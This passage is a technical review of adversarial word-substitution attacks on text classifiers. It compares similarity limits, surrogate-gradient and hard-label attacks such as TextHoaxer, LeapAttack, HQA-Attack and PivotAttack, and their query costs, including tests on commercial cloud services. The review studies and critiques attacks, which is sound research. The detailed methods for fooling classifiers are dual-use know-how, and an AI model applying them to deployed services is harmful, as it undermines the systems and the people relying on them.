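The weight c penalises a fall in similarity but doesn't cap it. In the earlier example, where the margin loss is 8, an attack with c = 20 lowers the total loss by bringing the margin loss to zero as long as similarity falls by less than 8/20 = 0.4. With c = 200, the fall must be less than 0.04. These thresholds also vary from text to text. If the model is less confident in the correct label and the margin loss starts at 2, they drop to 0.1 and 0.01. A soft penalty therefore allows the largest fall in similarity on texts that the model classifies most confidently.

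TextGrad's fluency penalty has a different weakness. For each changed word, it adds the difference ℓ(new word) − ℓ(old word), where ℓ measures how badly a masked language model predicts the word. This difference is negative when the new word is more predictable than the old one, so the penalty rewards replacing unusual words even if doing so does nothing to fool the victim model.

Fluency has the same problem with antonyms as ordinary embeddings do. In "the film was ___", both "good" and "bad" are easy to predict, so swapping one for the other barely affects fluency. TextGrad and T-PGD therefore both need a separate rule against antonyms.

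### How far can a small change in meaning move the victim?

All the limits based on similarity depend on a second model to measure meaning. An attack succeeds when the change is small by that model's measure but has a large effect on the victim model. In June 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated how large this discrepancy can be.

Their measuring model gives every text a vector of length 1, and the budget η is the maximum distance allowed between the original's vector and the altered text's. This is therefore the same as requiring a cosine similarity of at least 1 − η²/2, so η = 0.1 means a similarity of at least 0.995. A minimum similarity thus also keeps the altered text's vector within a ball around the original's, but in the space of the model that measures meaning.

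Real text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so they describe small changes by a continuous vector u. Its entries might, for example, shift the weights in a mixture of tokens. For small u, each model's output moves roughly in proportion to u. If J_M contains the rates at which the victim's vector changes with each entry of u, and J_P contains the same rates for the measuring model, then

- (shift in the victim's vector)² ≈ uᵀAu, with A = J_MᵀJ_M
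- (change in measured meaning)² ≈ uᵀBu, with B = J_PᵀJ_P.

The attacker maximises uᵀAu while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². The highest value of the ratio uᵀAu / uᵀBu is the top generalised eigenvalue of (A, B), the largest number λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. The largest possible shift is therefore η√λ.

For an example with two numbers in u, let A be a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, and let B be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4. Then

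(shift)² = 9u_1² + u_2² and (change in meaning)² = u_1² + 4u_2².

The eigenvalues are 9/1 = 9 and 1/4. The attacker can use the whole budget of η = 0.1 on one of the two numbers.

| Choice of u | Change in measured meaning | Shift in the victim |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first choice is the best available, because η√λ = 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Suppose the margin, which is the distance from the victim's vector to the boundary where its predicted label changes, is 0.2. If the boundary lies in the direction of the first shift, a shift of 0.3 is enough to cross it.

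If the boundary lies in the direction of the second shift, the attacker can achieve a shift of at most 0.05, and the prediction stays the same. The top eigenvalue is still 9, so it can't determine on its own whether the prediction changes. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore define a second quantity, Σ, which counts only movement towards the boundary. In the example, Σ is 9 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. The prediction can change if η√Σ is greater than the margin, so the smallest budget that works is the margin divided by √Σ. That budget is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067 in the first case and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the second.

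The ratio has no upper limit if some change affects the victim model but not the measuring model. For example, swapping "good" and "bad" within a sentence leaves an averaged sentence vector the same, so the measured change is zero. In their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small amount to B so that a change in any direction has a nonzero measured size.

### The test on FinBERT

The experiment tested the theory on FinBERT, a classifier for financial text, using 190 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly. A small Sentence-BERT encoder served as the measuring model.

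The direction that moved FinBERT's vector most was usually not the one that moved it most towards the boundary. In the experiments with mixtures of tokens, λ was typically about 110 times as large as Σ, so the largest shift was about ten times the largest shift towards the boundary. A guarantee based on λ is valid in the linear model, but it is so conservative that it could rule out a changed prediction only for very small budgets.

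The linear approximation was also accurate only up to a budget of about η = 0.03. Beyond that, the predicted shift kept growing while the actual shift levelled off, because a mixture of token embeddings can't leave their convex hull.

For comparison, they generated up to 40 real paraphrases of each sentence. None was within η = 0.25 of its original, and the approximation began to fail at about an eighth of that distance. The theory is therefore accurate only for changes smaller than those made by any paraphrase they generated.

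At the largest budgets, the formula predicted that an attack could change FinBERT's answer on about 97% of sentences, but searching the paraphrases found a successful one for only 39%. Part of the gap comes from the small number of paraphrases. The search succeeded on 11% of sentences with four paraphrases each and 31% with 25, so a larger search would probably succeed on more. The rest of the gap comes from the formula, which underestimated, for every sentence, how much the meaning had to change.

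The formula was much better at ranking sentences. When one sentence had a successful paraphrase within a typical budget and another did not, it identified the more vulnerable one 91% of the time. Its predicted budgets had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the smallest change that worked. It is therefore useful for finding the texts on which a classifier is most fragile, but not for calculating how much change each text can withstand.

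### Which limits constrain meaning

An ε-ball, whether around each word or the whole text, limits how far the embeddings can move but not how much the meaning can change. Distance is measured in the victim model's own embeddings, and the attack searches for places where those embeddings lead to the wrong answer. A cap on the number of changed words limits neither distance nor change in meaning, but it leaves most of the text unchanged.

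A limit can constrain meaning only if it uses information from outside the victim model. Synonym sets use dictionaries and counter-fitted vectors, and similarity floors use a separate encoder. Both are only as good as their source, which may treat "bride" and "groom" as near-synonyms. In the convex hull of a synonym set, only the corners are listed words, so the constraint on meaning holds only if the attack ends on one of them. Soft penalties can use the same sources, but they let the attack lose some meaning if that helps it succeed. Only Wang and colleagues' first condition has a human reader judge the text directly, and it preserves the label but not necessarily the rest of the meaning.

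## What can embedding search do when only the predicted label is visible?

Suppose a swap lowers a classifier's confidence in the correct label from 99% to 95%. A score-based attacker sees the drop and knows that the swap helped, but an attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell, because the label hasn't changed. Near the original text, almost every query returns the same label, so the attacker can't rank words, compare synonyms or compute a gradient.

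An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still use embeddings in two ways. One is to compute gradients on a surrogate model and use the victim model only to test the resulting texts. The other is to search in a separate set of word vectors, usually the counter-fitted ones, and use the victim's labels to check which texts still fool it.

### Gradients from a surrogate model

GBDA suits the surrogate approach because its last step samples ordinary texts from the optimised probabilities, and the attacker can send those texts to any model. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, fine-tuned for each task. They then sampled up to 1,000 texts and tried them on a different victim model until it mislabelled one. The victims tokenise text differently from GPT-2, but this doesn't stop the attack because they receive plain text.

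The table shows the victim's accuracy before and after the attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Victim | AG's News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.1% → 8.8% (107) | 97.3% → 2.6% (43) | 93.0% → 8.5% (116) |
| ALBERT | 94.7% → 7.5% (84) | 97.5% → 5.9% (76) | 93.8% → 13.1% (157) |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% → 10.7% (130) | not reported | 95.2% → 17.4% (205) |
| XLNet | not reported | not reported | 93.8% → 12.1% (149) |

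On MNLI, the accuracy of RoBERTa and XLNet fell from about 87% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the version of the test.

The texts had to change more to achieve this. On AG's News, the texts that GBDA optimised and tested on GPT-2 had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals, while those it tested on the other models averaged 0.67 to 0.69. Guo and colleagues also found that lowering the weight on the similarity penalty helped texts work on other models. A larger change is more likely to cross several models' decision boundaries at once, but also more likely to alter the text's meaning.

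GBDA did much worse when Yuan and colleagues tested it. On AG's News, it succeeded on 67% of texts against ALBERT and 69% against RoBERTa, compared with the 92% and 89% implied by the accuracies in the table. On the short sentences of SST-2, it succeeded 54% to 58% of the time, and against XLNet it changed 45% of the words. The settings probably differed, and as with the white-box version, the weight on similarity could explain much of the gap.

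### Surrogates trained on other data

An attacker who can't see inside the victim model may not have its training data either. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this matters for T-PGD, which takes its gradients from a surrogate, a fine-tuned BERT model. They attacked a BERT classifier trained on SST-2, using surrogates trained on three sets of reviews.

| Surrogate's training data | Attack success rate | Similarity |
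|---|---|---|
| SST-2, as for the victim | 97.0% | 0.92 |
| Amazon reviews | 96.4% | 0.91 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.3% | 0.90 |

The attacker therefore needs to know the task but not the exact training data. This was a fairly easy case, though, because all three surrogates classified English reviews as positive or negative, and the surrogate and victim were both BERT models. In separate tests with the same training data, attacks using a BERT surrogate succeeded on 94% to 97% of SST-2 texts against RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. Yuan and colleagues did not test a surrogate that differed from the victim in both training data and kind of model.

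All these figures also depend on testing many candidates. When Yuan and colleagues sent RoBERTa the finished texts that T-PGD had made against BERT, only 45% fooled it. When T-PGD could test each new candidate on RoBERTa and stop at the first success, the rate was 95%. With this kind of repeated testing, even random noise in place of gradients still reached 57%. Finished texts from a particle swarm attack, which uses no gradients, transferred almost as well as T-PGD's (also about 45%). A surrogate's gradients seem to be good at producing promising candidates, but the attacker still needs queries to find out which ones work.

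The attacks need a moderate number of queries. Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD averaged 211 queries and GBDA averaged 103. Limiting T-PGD to 500 steps cut its average to about 90 queries but lowered its success rate from 97% to 89%.

In both attacks, the surrogate alone determines the direction of the search, and the victim's predicted labels are used only to decide when to stop.

An attacker who can send only a few texts has to predict which ones will fool the victim model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, do this with several surrogate models. For each text, they take a weighted sum of the surrogates' margins between the correct label and the most likely wrong one. They can't know which surrogate most resembles the victim, so they run the attack with many sets of weights. Each run swaps more words than the limit allows, then undoes the least useful swaps. To choose among the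 results, they look for texts whose close variants also fool the surrogates, since a text that works only in one exact form probably exploits a quirk of those models.

SEP-Attack uses no gradients, which it describes as hard to apply because text is discrete and models use different tokenisers. GBDA's results suggest that the tokenisers, at least, are not a serious obstacle.

### Starting from a text that already fools the victim

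Alternatively, the attacker can learn directly from the victim model's labels. This requires text near the decision boundary, where a single word swap can change the label, so each query is informative.

In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) pick 30% of the positions in a text at random and replace the words there one by one with random synonyms until the victim model gives a wrong label. They then restore as many of the original words as they can while the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for texts that are closer to the original and still get a wrong label.

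Most later attacks use a similar random start, which produces poor adversarial texts. In one test on AG's News, the starting texts differed from the originals in 44% of their words and had an average similarity of only 0.30. But the victim model already misclassifies the starting text, so every later step can reject any change that restores the correct label.

The random start determines the attack success rate, because the attack succeeds whenever the start finds a text that fools the victim and stops otherwise. Later steps affect only how close the final text is to the original. In one comparison of seven methods on MR, a set of sentences from film reviews, each method reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0%. The methods therefore have to be compared on similarity and perturbation rate.

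*LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which ran that comparison, describes the shared figure as an upper bound on the success rate. That is too strong, because the random start tries only a few of the possible combinations and could miss one that works, though there is little room for improvement when accuracy is already at 1%. The bigger problem is that a success rate of 99% includes texts that have lost much of their meaning.

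### TextHoaxer

Like other population methods, the genetic algorithm needs many queries. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) is designed to work with at most 1,000 queries, so it keeps a single text and moves it through the counter-fitted embedding space.

Let E be a matrix with one row for each original word's vector, and let E′ be the same matrix for the altered text. The perturbation matrix is

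P = E′ − E.

Its row p_i is the step from word i to its replacement, and is zero if the word hasn't changed. TextHoaxer writes each step as a size γ_i times a direction and tries to minimise

−sim(x, x′) + 0.1 · Σ‖p_i‖² + 0.1 · Σ|γ_i|,

as long as the victim's label stays wrong. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, as measured by a sentence encoder. The second keeps each replacement close to the word it replaces. The third is a sparsity term, meant to shrink unnecessary changes to zero so that the original words return.

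The similarity term has no usable gradient, because the text changes in jumps as P varies. TextHoaxer therefore estimates one by trial:

1. Draw a random direction u_i for every word and form a nearby perturbation with rows p_i + 0.5·u_i.
2. Turn it into text. Starting from the original, replace the words with the largest perturbations first, each by the synonym whose vector is nearest to the perturbed position. Stop as soon as the victim gives a wrong label.
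3. Compare the new text's similarity to the original with that of the current text. If similarity has risen, move P towards the random directions. If it has fallen, move P away from them.

Suppose similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The estimated gradient for word i is then −(0.10/0.5)·u_i = −0.2·u_i. If u_i is (0.4, −0.2), the estimate is (−0.08, 0.04). Because the attack is minimising, it moves p_i in the opposite direction, a little further along (0.4, −0.2). It also adjusts the sizes γ_i, and finally returns the most similar text it found.

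So the estimated gradient is for similarity to the original text, not for the victim's loss. The victim's labels only determine how many words must change in step 2. The estimate is also very rough. For a 20-word text with 300 numbers per vector, P has 6,000 entries, and each trial provides only one number, the change in similarity, to adjust them all. If one replacement improved the text and another made it worse, both get the same credit.

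With 1,000 queries against BERT, TextHoaxer reached an average similarity of 0.67 on MR and changed 11.9% of words, compared with 0.63 and 14.5% for the genetic algorithm. The difference was smaller on the long IMDB reviews, with 0.85 and 5.2% for TextHoaxer and 0.83 and 5.6% for the genetic algorithm. When people ranked the texts from six attacks by similarity to the originals, TextHoaxer and the genetic algorithm tied with an average rank of 3.39. The worst attack averaged 3.67, so either readers find the differences between these attacks hard to see or 20 original texts were too few to show them.

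As with earlier attacks, some successes are doubtful. TextHoaxer turned "an intense and effective film about loneliness" into a "ponderous" one, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. "Ponderous" is a criticism, so the new label may be correct.

### LeapAttack

LeapAttack also works in the counter-fitted space, but it tests real synonyms and uses the steps to them as its trial directions instead of random ones. A random direction rarely points at an actual synonym, and rounding to the nearest synonym can leave some synonyms permanently out of reach.

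After the random start, each round goes as follows.

1. Put original words back, starting with those whose return leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop just before the victim's label becomes correct.
2. For each word that is still changed, draw five synonyms from a list of 50 and query the victim with each of them in place.
3. Score a synonym +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it becomes correct. Subtract the average score from each to get its weight.
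4. Multiply each synonym's difference vector (its embedding minus that of the current replacement) by its weight, add up the results and divide by the number of synonyms minus one. This is the estimated gradient.
5. Choose the synonym from the full list whose difference vector points most nearly in the direction of the estimate.
6. Rebuild the text from the original, inserting the chosen replacements until the victim is wrong again.

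In symbols, the estimate in step 4 is

g = Σ (μ_l − μ̄) · d_l / (k − 1),

where μ_l is the score of synonym l, μ̄ is the average score, d_l is the difference vector and k is the number of synonyms tested.

This example uses four tested synonyms and vectors of two numbers. Two synonyms keep the label wrong and two don't, so the average score is 0 and each weight is +1 or −1.

| Synonym | Difference vector | Victim's label | Weight | Cosine with estimate |
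|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.1) | wrong | +1 | 0.45 |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | wrong | +1 | 0.95 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.4) | correct | −1 | −0.86 |
| D | (0, 0.2) | correct | −1 | −0.71 |
| E | (0.3, −0.2) | not tested | none | 0.98 |

The weighted sum is (0.6, −0.6), and dividing by 3 gives (0.2, −0.2). LeapAttack chooses E, although it has never sent E to the victim. The embedding space lets the attacker use a few answers to infer something about synonyms it hasn't tested. This works only if words that are close in the counter-fitted space also have similar effects on the victim.

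Unlike TextHoaxer's estimate, this one is about the victim model and points towards words that keep the label wrong. Similarity probably improves because a more effective replacement in one position lets the attack restore original words elsewhere.

The formula also shows why LeapAttack restores words first. If all five synonyms get the same label, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing about direction from the five queries. This happens 59% of the time far from the boundary, where each synonym might have a 90% chance of keeping the label wrong, but only 6% of the time at the boundary, where that chance is 50%.

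Ye and colleagues measured what each part contributes in an attack on a small convolutional network. The table gives similarity and perturbation rate.

| Version | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0.30, 43.9% | 0.34, 31.3% |
| No restoring of words before the estimate | 0.70, 15.5% | 0.69, 13.6% |
| Random synonyms in place of the estimate | 0.71, 13.3% | 0.89, 4.5% |
| Full attack | 0.79, 9.0% | 0.93, 2.9% |

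On IMDB, restoring words and then choosing synonyms at random produces almost all of the improvement. The estimated gradient helps more on AG's News, but even there it raises similarity by only 0.08, after the other steps have raised it by 0.40. Testing more synonyms per word, up to ten, made almost no difference.

Against BERT, LeapAttack needed 750 to 2,908 queries per text before it stopped improving, depending on the dataset, while the genetic algorithm needed 1,905 to 10,431. Ye and colleagues note that Microsoft's text analysis service allowed 5,000 free requests a month in 2022. LeapAttack averaged 2,572 queries per text on AG's News, so that allowance would run out during the second news item.

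### HQA-Attack's objection to estimated gradients

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *HQA-Attack* that inaccurate gradient estimates make both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack waste queries. Their own attack keeps the random start but uses its queries differently.

HQA-Attack differs from LeapAttack mainly in how it restores original words. LeapAttack ranks the words once per round and restores them in that order. HQA-Attack ranks the remaining words again after each restoration, because restoring one word changes the benefit of restoring the others. With 20 changed words, this can take up to 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 queries.

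For each word that remains changed, HQA-Attack tests five random synonyms on the victim and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. It then draws five synonyms of that word and measures how each would affect similarity. It averages the steps towards them, with positive weights for those that raise similarity and negative weights for those that lower it. It then picks the synonym that best matches this average direction and still keeps the label wrong.

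HQA-Attack therefore still estimates a direction in embedding space, but it uses only the attacker's own sentence encoder, so the estimate requires no queries. The attacker queries the victim model only to confirm the final choice.

Liu and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries per text against BERT. The table shows similarity and perturbation rate.

| Dataset | Genetic algorithm | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
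|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63, 14.5% | 0.67, 11.9% | 0.62, 14.6% | 0.74, 11.1% |
| AG's News | 0.61, 17.8% | 0.63, 15.8% | 0.63, 16.1% | 0.74, 11.0% |
| IMDB | 0.83, 5.6% | 0.85, 5.2% | 0.84, 5.0% | 0.89, 3.6% |

HQA-Attack is clearly ahead, but the ranking of TextHoaxer and LeapAttack under a tight budget is uncertain. LeapAttack reaches a similarity of only 0.62 on MR here with 1,000 queries, less than TextHoaxer, but its own paper reports 0.68 after 750 queries. One possible explanation is that the two tests count the queries for the random start differently.

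Liu and colleagues also removed the direction estimate from HQA-Attack, so that it chose at random among synonyms that kept the label wrong. Against the convolutional network on AG's News, similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.79, still well above the 0.72 that the complete LeapAttack reached in the same study. This supports their objection and suggests that their own direction estimate is not very important. Adding HQA-Attack's method of restoring words to LeapAttack raised its similarity only from 0.72 to 0.75, so better restoration doesn't fully explain the gap between the two attacks either.

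The HQA-Attack paper also reports attacks on two commercial services, with a limit of 350 queries for each of 100 film review sentences. On Google Cloud, HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for TextHoaxer and 0.73 for LeapAttack. On Alibaba Cloud, it reached 0.83, while the other two both reached 0.78. HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer changed almost the same share of words on both services, so the gain over TextHoaxer came from choosing better replacements. These tests date from 2023 and don't show how the same services would perform now.

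### Starting from the original text instead

All of these attacks use much of their budget to repair the damage from the random start. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) and *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoid this by working outwards from the unaltered text. *PivotAttack* also criticises "opaque continuous relaxations", but its main objection is to starting far from the original text, not to noise in the gradient estimates.

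An attack that starts from the original text still has to get information from queries that nearly all return the same label. PivotAttack does this by altering many words at once to find a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label in place even when the rest of the text is randomly changed. It scores a group by the share of these altered texts that keep the original label. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not quite enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was, so those are the words to attack.

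PivotAttack builds its set of pivot words one word at a time. Each possible addition is like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, and each query is one pull. A standard bandit algorithm directs queries to the additions that are hardest to tell apart rather than to obviously bad ones. This stage may use up to 80% of the query budget. PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the counter-fitted space and, among the texts that change the victim's predicted label, keeps the one most similar to the original. It stops early on texts whose label hardly ever changes under random masking.

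With the settings Liang and colleagues use, the bandit algorithm guarantees only that, with a probability of at least 15%, the chosen set's rate is within 0.9 of the best rate. Rates run from 0 to 1, so this rules out almost nothing. They describe the method as rigorous, but it has to be judged by its results.

Without the shared random start, success rates differ again. Liang and colleagues compared them with a limit of 100 queries per text.

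| Victim and dataset | PivotAttack | LimeAttack | LeapAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 47.5% | 40.1% | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| BERT, Yelp | 9.7% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, MR | 32.1% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Yelp | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3, MR | 62.2% | 51.2% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3, Yelp | 39.8% | 38.6% | 29.8% | 25.5% |

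The Qwen2.5 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the Gemma 3 model has 1 billion. Gemma 3 answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Both models are newer than BERT but very small for 2026.

LeapAttack's success rate against BERT on MR was about 99% in its own paper and is 38% here. The smaller query budget explains some of the drop. A limit on the share of changed words probably explains much of the rest, since every attack in this comparison changed only about 5% to 6% of the words on this dataset. Yelp reviews are harder to attack because they average 133 words, so 100 queries don't allow one per word.

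PivotAttack's lead is large on BERT and small on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5. The comparison left out HQA-Attack, so it doesn't show whether PivotAttack improves on the best attack with a random start. The results do suggest that the starting point matters. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random in an attack on an older recurrent network, the success rate on MR fell from 50.6% to 46.0%, still slightly above LeapAttack's 45.2%. On Yelp it fell from 16.8% to 13.7%, compared with 10.9% for LeapAttack.

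Guo, Zhong and colleagues (July 2026) still use a random start in *LBA*, defending it as quick and practical when queries are scarce. They argue that the problem is greedy search, which never undoes a choice. LBA keeps revisiting all the positions that the random start changed. It scores each new text by its quality and by how often changes at that position have fooled the victim before, and sends only the promising ones to the victim, so rejected texts use no queries. On six models, including GPT-4o, they report better results than earlier hard-label attacks. Like PivotAttack, LBA does not estimate a gradient or follow a direction through an embedding space.

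## How many queries and how much computing does it save?

A word-level attack needs queries to the victim model, forward and backward passes on the attacker's own hardware, and time, and a method that reduces one can increase another. Queries cost money, and the service may limit or block them. Attacks that search embeddings on a surrogate model mostly replace queries with passes, so a paper that counts only queries leaves out most of the computing they need.

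For a white-box attacker, a query is just another forward pass on their own machine, so only computing and time matter.

### Long reviews

Guo and colleagues compared GBDA with three greedy attacks that use BERT's output probabilities. GBDA used GPT-2 as its surrogate and needed only BERT's predicted labels. The table gives the average number of queries per text, with BERT's accuracy after the attack in brackets. BAE is a 2020 attack that, like BERT-ATTACK, takes its candidate words from BERT.

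| Dataset | GBDA | BERT-ATTACK | BAE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 116 (8.5%) | 454 (11.4%) | 592 (24.0%) | 1,134 (13.6%) |
| Yelp | 43 (2.6%) | 273 (5.1%) | 434 (12.0%) | 743 (6.6%) |
| AG's News | 107 (8.8%) | 213 (10.6%) | 419 (13.0%) | 357 (12.6%) |
| MNLI, changing the premise | 133 (10.8%) | 44 (11.9%) | 120 (36.2%) | 152 (25.3%) |
| MNLI, changing the hypothesis | 37 (2.3%) | 19 (7.9%) | 68 (25.4%) | 78 (9.6%) |

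The saving is largest on long texts, because greedy search uses one query per word just to rank the words, while GBDA uses one query per sample whatever the text's length. IMDB reviews average 215 words and Yelp reviews 157, compared with 43 for AG's News. GBDA needed about a tenth as many queries as TextFooler on IMDB and a seventeenth as many on Yelp. On MNLI's short sentences, BERT-ATTACK needed a third to a half as many queries as GBDA.

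GBDA saved queries even though its texts were more similar to the originals than those of TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK on every dataset. BAE's texts were more similar still, but they fooled BERT less often. With a heavier similarity penalty, however, GBDA needed more samples, and therefore more queries, to reach the same success rate.

The comparison may not be exact. In one passage, Guo and colleagues say BERT-ATTACK cuts accuracy on AG's News from 94.2% to 10.6%, but their table lists the starting accuracy as 95.1%, so some results for the older attacks may come from a different copy of BERT.

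GBDA probably spent most of its queries on texts where it never succeeded. On AG's News, the attack failed on 8.8% of texts. If each of these used the full limit of 1,000 queries, together they would account for 88 of the average of 107 queries per text, and the remaining texts would have needed only about 20 each. The same calculation gives about 34 for IMDB and 17 for Yelp. This explanation fits all the transfer results in the paper, because the average number of queries is always slightly above ten times the percentage of texts on which the attack failed. An attacker who gave up on each text after 100 samples would save most of the queries and probably lose a much smaller share of the successes.

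On MNLI, when GBDA changed the premise, failures would also account for 108 of its average of 133 queries per text, leaving about 28 for each of the other texts. BERT-ATTACK averaged 44 over all texts. GBDA's poor result there may therefore be due more to its high limit on samples than to sentence length.

### Short sentences

Yuan and colleagues tested six attacks against XLNet on SST-2, where sentences average 16.5 words. PWWS is a 2019 greedy attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

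| Attack | Victim's output used | Queries | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | probabilities | 5,114 | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| T-PGD | label | 211 | 97.3% | 14.8% |
| PWWS | probabilities | 147 | 77.3% | 20.2% |
| GBDA | label | 103 | 56.6% | 45.0% |
| TextFooler | probabilities | 97 | 89.2% | 20.2% |
| BERT-ATTACK | probabilities | 67 | 97.3% | 23.8% |

T-PGD used 24 times fewer queries than the particle swarm but three times more than BERT-ATTACK. Ranking 17 words takes only 17 queries, so a surrogate can save few queries at that step.

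Readers also need the success rate to interpret a query count. GBDA used about half as many queries as T-PGD here, but it failed on 43% of the sentences. Yuan and colleagues must also have limited or counted GBDA's queries differently from Guo and colleagues, because failures at 1,000 queries each would alone have brought the average to 434.

With its 500-step limit, T-PGD almost exactly matched TextFooler, at about 90 queries and 89% success, even though T-PGD uses only the victim's labels while TextFooler uses its probabilities. So on short sentences, the surrogate's gradients make up for the missing probabilities but don't save queries. BERT-ATTACK, which also uses the probabilities, needed fewer queries and succeeded more often than T-PGD did with this limit.

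### Passes on the attacker's hardware

For each text, GBDA makes 100 updates with ten samples each, so it runs 1,000 mixtures forward and backward through the surrogate. The fluency and similarity penalties need further passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so the surrogate passes alone take roughly as much computing as 3,000 queries to a victim of the same size.

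The number of queries GBDA saves per sample on the surrogate depends on the dataset. Compared with TextFooler, it saved 1,018 queries per IMDB review, or about one per sample. It saved 250 per text on AG's News, or one for every four samples, and 41 when it changed MNLI hypotheses, or one for every 24. GBDA runs 100 updates on every text, easy or hard, whereas greedy search stops as soon as the label changes.

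TextGrad is a white-box attack, so its computing can be counted in forward and backward passes. Each run takes 20 steps with 20 texts each, or 400 passes in each direction. Hou and colleagues report an average of 1.6 to 1.8 restarts. If that figure includes the first run, the average total is 640 to 720 passes in each direction. If it counts only later runs, the total is 1,040 to 1,120. Fewer steps would often be enough, since TextGrad overtook the best query-based attack in fewer than eight steps on every dataset.

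They also timed the attacks on SST-2.

| Attack | Seconds per text | Success rate against BERT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.0 | 82.8% |
| BAE | 1.2 | 86.6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 1.7 | 86.4% |
| TextGrad | 3.7 | 93.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 9.4 | 86.0% |
| GBDA | 11.4 | 85.7% |

The Bayesian attack, from 2022, uses no gradients. It fits a statistical model to the answers from earlier queries to choose each new query. This saves queries but takes nine times as long as TextFooler.

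Guo and colleagues describe GBDA's runtime of 20 seconds per text as similar to BERT-ATTACK's, but in this test GBDA was about seven times slower. Text length could explain the difference. Greedy search finishes attacking a short sentence after a few dozen queries, while GBDA still makes all 100 updates. Greedy search loses much of that advantage on a long review.

Runtime may depend more on the number of sequential steps than on the number of samples, because a graphics processor can handle a batch of samples together, but each step has to wait for the previous one. GBDA's 100 steps took about 0.11 seconds each. If the average of 1.6 to 1.8 counts all of TextGrad's runs, TextGrad took 32 to 36 steps, also at about 0.11 seconds each.

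For someone who already has a copy of the victim model, using gradients makes the attack slower on short sentences. TextGrad takes three and a half times as long as TextFooler, and its success rate is 11 percentage points higher.

### One query per text

An attacker can reduce the number of queries to one by completing the attack on a surrogate model and sending only the result to the target. Hou and colleagues measured how well such attacks transfer between BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2. TextGrad succeeded on 94% to 96% of texts against the model it was optimised on, but the resulting adversarial texts fooled the other models only 50% to 65% of the time.

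BAE's texts transferred between models 53% to 58% of the time. Averaged over the six pairs of models, TextGrad reached 57% and BAE 56%, so using gradients gave TextGrad almost no advantage in this setting. TextFooler's texts transferred only 21% to 38% of the time. Since BAE and TextGrad both get their candidate words from a language model, the choice of candidates may matter more for transfer than the search.

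### Finding important words by halves

Other methods save queries without gradients or a surrogate. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2025) replaces deletion ranking with a binary search. The search splits the text in half, removes each half in turn, and keeps the half whose removal lowers the correct label's probability more. It repeats this until one word is left.

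In their example, a classifier is 90% confident that "This movie is definitely the worst I have ever seen!" is negative.

| Removed | Confidence | Removed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is definitely the | 70% | worst I have ever seen | 40% |
| worst I | 30% | have ever seen | 60% |
| worst | 20% | I | 60% |

The method finds "worst" in six queries, where deletion ranking would take ten. Finding the first word in a text of n words takes about 2·log₂(n) queries, or around 15 for 200 words. The method stores the probabilities it has already measured, so later words take fewer new queries. On IMDB, it found ten words with an average of 57 queries, compared with 231 for deletion ranking. On AG's News, it needed 36 instead of 40.

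BinarySelect often finds different words from those that deletion ranking would choose. In 583 of 1,000 IMDB reviews, the ten words it found did not include the one that deletion ranked most important. Removing half a review at once can hide a strong word's effect among those of weak or opposing words.

BinarySelect makes the attack weaker. With at most 15 words changed, it reduced the average number of queries against BERT on Yelp by 32%, from 222 to 150, but accuracy under attack rose from 47.2% to 52.6%. On IMDB, queries fell from 317 to 173, while accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 70.0%. On AG's News, BinarySelect saved no queries and the attack was slightly weaker.

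Without a limit on changed words, BinarySelect can use more queries than deletion ranking. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, BinarySelect averaged 526 queries on IMDB and deletion ranking averaged 407, with nearly the same success. An attack that tries most of the words has to query the model for all the splits as well as the single words. Ghosh and Rusert calculated that the average would fall only to 341 even if the attacker knew in advance how many words had to be changed in each review and chose the better method accordingly.

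Hybrid Select, from Belde and colleagues, limits this problem by ranking single words only within the most important stretch. They report up to 25.82% fewer queries, but their example, a drop from 484 to 362 on IMDB, compares it with BinarySelect. Deletion ranking, the usual method, needed 425 queries on the same model, so Hybrid Select used 15% fewer.

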